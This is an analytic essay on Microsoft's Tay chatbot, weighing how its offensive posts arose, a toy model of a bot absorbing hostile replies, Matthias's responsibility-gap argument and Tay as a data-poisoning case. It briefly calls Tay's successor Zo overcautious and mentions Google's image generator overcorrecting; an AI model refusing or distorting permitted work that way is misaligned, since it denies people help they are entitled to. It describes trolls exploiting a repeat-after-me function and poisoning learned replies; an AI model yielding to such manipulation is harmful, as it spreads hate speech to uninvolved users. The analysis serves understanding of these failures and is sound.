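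He was making a prediction, not describing existing law, and he expected such a duty to be hard to enforce. People can develop AI without much visible infrastructure, and they may work far apart or build separate components without coordinating. A company can also keep a system's inner workings secret. The secrecy problem applies to Tay, but the others hardly do, because one large company built it and released it under its own name.

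Scherer did not say how much a developer would have to do. One possible standard is what careful developers already did at the time. Microsoft would do badly by that standard, since its own staff found that the Tay team had overlooked basic practices.

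## Whether Tay showed that learning systems are unpredictable

Some people concluded from Tay that nobody, however careful, can know what a program will do once it learns from the public. If they are right, Microsoft's failure to foresee the trouble is easier to excuse.

How far Tay shows that learning systems are unpredictable depends on how it produced its offensive posts. It could have repeated a user's words on request, chosen a reply from a stored collection, or composed a new reply from what it had learned. Microsoft never published the mechanism, so outsiders had to infer it from Tay's posts, the company's brief remarks and its earlier chatbot, XiaoIce.

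### Repeating a user's words

The evidence is strongest for repetition, because the user's request appears in the exchange just before Tay's post. In his apology, Peter Lee wrote that Microsoft was working on "the specific vulnerability that was exposed by the attack" but did not name it. Neville Hobson, a blogger who quoted the apology, guessed that Lee meant the repeat-after-me function.

It is less clear why Tay had this function. *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), a blog post, traces it to ALICE, a free chatbot program that follows hand-written rules. The blogger found rules for "repeat after me" and "repeat this" in a published copy of ALICE's files, and inferred that Microsoft had used ALICE or something similar and neglected to remove the rules. The evidence is thin, because many chatbots might have a command with such an obvious name, and when the blogger typed "repeat after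 me" into a working version of ALICE, it answered with three dots. Fortune wrote instead that Microsoft designed Tay to repeat people's statements to keep them talking, as earlier chatbots such as SmarterChild had done.

The posts Tay repeated at users' request don't show whether learning systems are unpredictable, because any program that posts whatever people ask it to will post slurs when asked.

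Tay may also have learned from the phrases it repeated. BuzzFeed News reported that trolls used the repeat-after-me function to teach Tay hate speech, which it later produced on its own. *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* also says that Tay added repeated phrases to its vocabulary. However, neither account traces a specific phrase from a user's request to a later post. Walker treated the function and Tay's learning as separate parts of the problem, which is safer given how little Microsoft disclosed.

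### Choosing a stored reply

*Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (Bishop, 2020) lists Tay among the chatbots that used partial lookup tables, which match possible user messages with ready-made replies. This fits Neff and Nagy's description of Tay and XiaoIce searching stored conversations to rank possible answers.

In *TayAndYou*, a blog post on Tay's technology, Smerity argued that Tay was toxic before its public release. Smerity found that one seemingly witty reply duplicated a response from a month earlier, and thought that most of the replies that drew attention, whether clever or offensive, were probably near copies of older ones. Tay's comments on photographs also came from a small set of phrases, which people could exploit by choosing an unsuitable picture. Smerity concluded that Tay may not have learned anything after its release.

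If so, the trolls exposed a problem that was already in Tay's training data, and Microsoft could have looked for it before the launch. But Smerity's example was a witty reply, not an offensive one, and the post gives no count of how many offensive replies were copies.

A near copy doesn't prove that Tay used a lookup table, either. Smerity thought Tay probably ran on a recurrent neural network, a program that learns from examples and produces a reply one word at a time. A network that has fitted its examples too closely can reproduce them almost exactly, so its output would look much like a stored reply.

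### Composing a new reply

A program can compose sentences without understanding them. Smerity's simplest example is Mark V. Shaney, a program that posted on the discussion network Usenet in 1984. It chose each word according to how often that word had followed the previous few words in its source text. After "once upon a", it would very probably choose "time". Google later trained a neural network on film and television subtitles and asked it what was immoral. The network produced "the fact that you have a child". Smerity thought this was essentially a randomly generated film quote, though the press treated it as something deeper.

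Tay may well have composed, rather than copied, its remark that Ricky Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". The remark mentioned both the person and the subject in the user's question, and it made little sense. But Gervais is a well-known atheist, so Tay could have copied an old tweet about him.

Tay's reply about the Holocaust, "It was made up", is harder to classify. New America attributes it to Tay's ability to identify "the Holocaust" as a noun and associate it with material from its training or later conversations. But the words are so general that they could equally have been a stored reply to a question about some other event.

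Tay may well have used more than one method to produce replies. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (2018) describes a Microsoft system that retrieved some replies from a database of human conversations and generated others with a neural network trained on the same database. Retrieval gave good replies on popular topics, and the network could respond on topics the database did not cover. This was XiaoIce's design two years after Tay, so Tay may not have worked the same way.

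### What Tay learned after its release

Microsoft connected the offensive posts with learning, saying in an early statement quoted by Fortune that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." But learning could mean two things. A chatbot can adapt to one person, remembering that person's name or jokes, or it can add what one person says to the material it uses with everyone. Hostile users can corrupt its replies to strangers only in the second case.

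Microsoft's publicity suggested at least the first. A news report that Bishop quotes gives a longer version of the company's promise, that Tay would get smarter "so the experience can be more personalised for you". *Chatbot Deployment Considerations* goes much further and states, citing Neff and Nagy, that Tay saved every new conversation in a database and retrained itself on it. Neff and Nagy do describe Tay as storing and searching conversations, but they also say they did not aim to show its inner workings, so their study is weak support for such a definite claim.

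*Chatbot Deployment Considerations* also says that Tay went from calling humans "super cool" to hating everybody "in minutes", but the times it lists for the two posts are more than 12 hours apart. A few selected posts can't show that Tay was becoming more hostile overall, especially if users had asked it to repeat some of them. Showing a trend would require comparing the share of hostile posts from hour to hour, after removing the ones that Tay merely repeated.

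### A toy example

A simplified example, which is not Tay's algorithm, shows what someone could predict about a bot that learns from hostile users. Suppose a bot starts with 60 ordinary replies, stores any new reply that users teach it, and answers each message by picking a stored reply at random. If users teach it 100 hostile replies, 100 of its 160 stored replies, or 62.5%, are hostile.

Nobody can predict the next reply, because each one has only a 1 in 160 chance of being picked, but the drift is easy to predict. About 625 of the bot's next 1,000 posts will be hostile, and the number will nearly always fall between 580 and 670. The chance of ten posts in a row without a hostile one is about 1 in 18,000.

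The designer would not know beforehand how many hostile replies users would add. If they add *h* of them, the hostile share is *h*/(60 + *h*). The table shows the result for a bot that posts 100 times a minute, roughly as fast as Tay did.

| Hostile replies added | Hostile share | Hostile posts per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | About 2 |
| 10 | 14.3% | About 14 |
| 60 | 50% | 50 |
| 100 | 62.5% | About 63 |

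Even one hostile reply would lead to a steady stream of offensive posts. A designer who knows that some users will try to corrupt the bot, and that it will accept what they send, can therefore expect trouble without knowing the size of the attack.

Real chatbots are more complicated. A bot that chose the most relevant reply would use hostile ones mainly when somebody raised a matching subject, so most conversations might seem fine. A bot that composed its replies could produce insults that no user had written. But in both cases, a designer could expect more hostile input to produce more hostile posts. If Smerity was right about Tay's training data, some of the original 60 replies were already hostile, and the designer could have found them by checking.

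### The responsibility gap

The best-known argument that unpredictability removes blame predates Tay by 12 years. Andreas Matthias, then at the University of Kassel in Germany, made it in *The responsibility gap* (2004).

People traditionally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. Matthias objected that the makers of learning machines are "in principle not capable of predicting" how those machines will behave, so nobody can fairly hold them morally responsible or liable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarises the reasoning behind his objection: the less people can directly control a technology or intervene in its behaviour, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it. Matthias thought society had to either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional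 ideas of responsibility could not bridge.

With the words "in principle," Matthias included even careful companies in his argument, because a machine that keeps learning can change after the company has finished testing it. He was not excusing a company that skipped a test it should have run.

Of Tay's posts, the remark about Gervais fits the argument best, assuming Tay composed it. The user had asked an innocent question. No engineer had written the answer, and any trolls who had taught Tay to talk about Hitler had probably not been thinking of Gervais. Tay could not be blamed, because it didn't understand what it was saying. Everyone involved could honestly say that they had not chosen the sentence or foreseen it.

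The argument is much weaker for the other kinds of post. Users who asked Tay to repeat a slogan knew exactly what it would say, and Microsoft had chosen the original training data from which Tay reused hostile replies.

### Foreseeable in kind

A good reply to Matthias, even for posts that Tay composed, is that people can be to blame for a kind of harm without being able to predict its details. Someone who stores fireworks next to a furnace is to blame for the fire even if they couldn't have said which firework would go off first. Microsoft could have predicted that Tay would post something offensive about Hitler, even though it could not have predicted the sentence about Gervais.

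Roman Yampolskiy, who headed a cybersecurity laboratory at the University of Louisville and had written about how AI could become dangerous, said in TechRepublic's *Why Microsoft's 'Tay' AI bot went wrong* that Tay's behaviour "was to be expected." He explained that a system designed to learn from its users will come to reflect their behaviour, and that its makers have to teach it what is inappropriate, as parents teach children. He found Tay's behaviour understandable, but this did not excuse Microsoft, because by his account the company had not done that teaching.

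Yampolskiy was speaking after the event, as was Snopes, whose writer thought the experiment had gone bad "probably predictably". But Yampolskiy also pointed to an earlier case, in which IBM's question-answering system Watson started swearing after it learned from Urban Dictionary, a website of slang. The case is not a close match for an attack by trolls, because Watson didn't learn the language from people trying to corrupt it. It does show that developers already had a public example of a system picking up offensive language from unsuitable material.

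A defender of Matthias could object that almost anything is foreseeable if described vaguely enough. Every company knows that its product might somehow cause harm, and it would be unfair to blame it for every accident on that basis. The prediction has to be specific enough to suggest a precaution. The prediction that strangers would send Tay racist material, and that Tay might post it or something like it, was specific enough. Developers of simpler chatbots already used word filters to guard against this.

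Matthias's choice between abandoning learning machines and accepting a responsibility gap is also too narrow for this case. Microsoft could have kept the chatbot but stopped it from learning from the public, or done without it, as it soon did. Tay was entertainment, so Microsoft could give it up, which may be unrealistic for a machine that a hospital or an army depends on.

Tay's unpredictability was also partly a design choice, since Microsoft had built some in to make the chatbot seem more human. Microsoft obviously did not intend this result, but it can hardly use randomness it added itself as an excuse.

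Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues discuss Matthias's argument and accept that chatbots' behaviour can be hard to foresee because their workings are complicated or partly random. They still hold Tay's makers accountable. New America similarly accepts that there are fundamental limits on how well people can interpret machine learning, but describes what happened to Tay as the result of design choices, not as inevitable.

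None of the independent works that discuss Wired's coverage of Tay reports that the magazine drew a lesson about unpredictability. New America cites Davey Alba's article for the idea that Tay held up a mirror to society, which suggests that Tay's behavior was predictable, because a mirror shows whatever is in front of it. Some of the stories that Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues studied blamed Tay's machine-learning code, which is different from calling it unpredictable.

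### Data poisoning and later comparisons

More recent work often treats Tay as a security failure. *Decoding the Black Box* (Tallam, 2025), a paper on AI governance, uses Tay as a case study of what happens when a system lacks safeguards against "data poisoning and adversarial inputs". Tallam writes that malicious users exploited weaknesses in Tay's learning algorithm by flooding it with offensive language.

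Data poisoning changes what a system has learned, so it can affect replies to people who had no part in the attack, as in the toy example. An adversarial input is a message designed to get a bad response immediately, and it doesn't have to change the system. A request to repeat a slogan is closer to an adversarial input. Tay's reply about Gervais would be a result of poisoning if trolls had taught it to talk that way, but not if the language came from its original training data. Tallam doesn't separate these cases, and relies on a 2016 press report instead of new evidence about how Tay worked.

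Tallam writes that AI often brings unpredictable risks, but presents Tay's failure as one that better security could have prevented. *Chatbot Deployment Considerations*, written around 2020 but posted online in 2025, says that Tay did exactly what its makers had programmed it to do, and that with a chatbot designed to learn from conversations on Twitter, "the outcome was certain". The outcome was not certain, however, because Microsoft could have controlled what Tay learned.

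*Report 927* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, is TechRepublic's article on why Tay went wrong. The database's own title for the incident describes only what Tay allegedly did, which was to post racist, sexist and antisemitic content, and gives no cause. This is sensible, because Microsoft never disclosed the mechanism.

*Why, though?*, a look back at Tay in the business newsletter The Hustle, compares Google's image generator with Zo, Tay's overcautious successor. The generator had produced inaccurate pictures of people of colour as American Founding Fathers and Nazi soldiers. The article presents this as another case of overcorrection but does not say what caused it, so the comparison is not evidence that Google's system had learned bad behaviour from the public. The article adds that newer chatbots face both abuse by users and "hallucinations",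 in which they make up false information. A chatbot can hallucinate even if it has learned nothing since its release.
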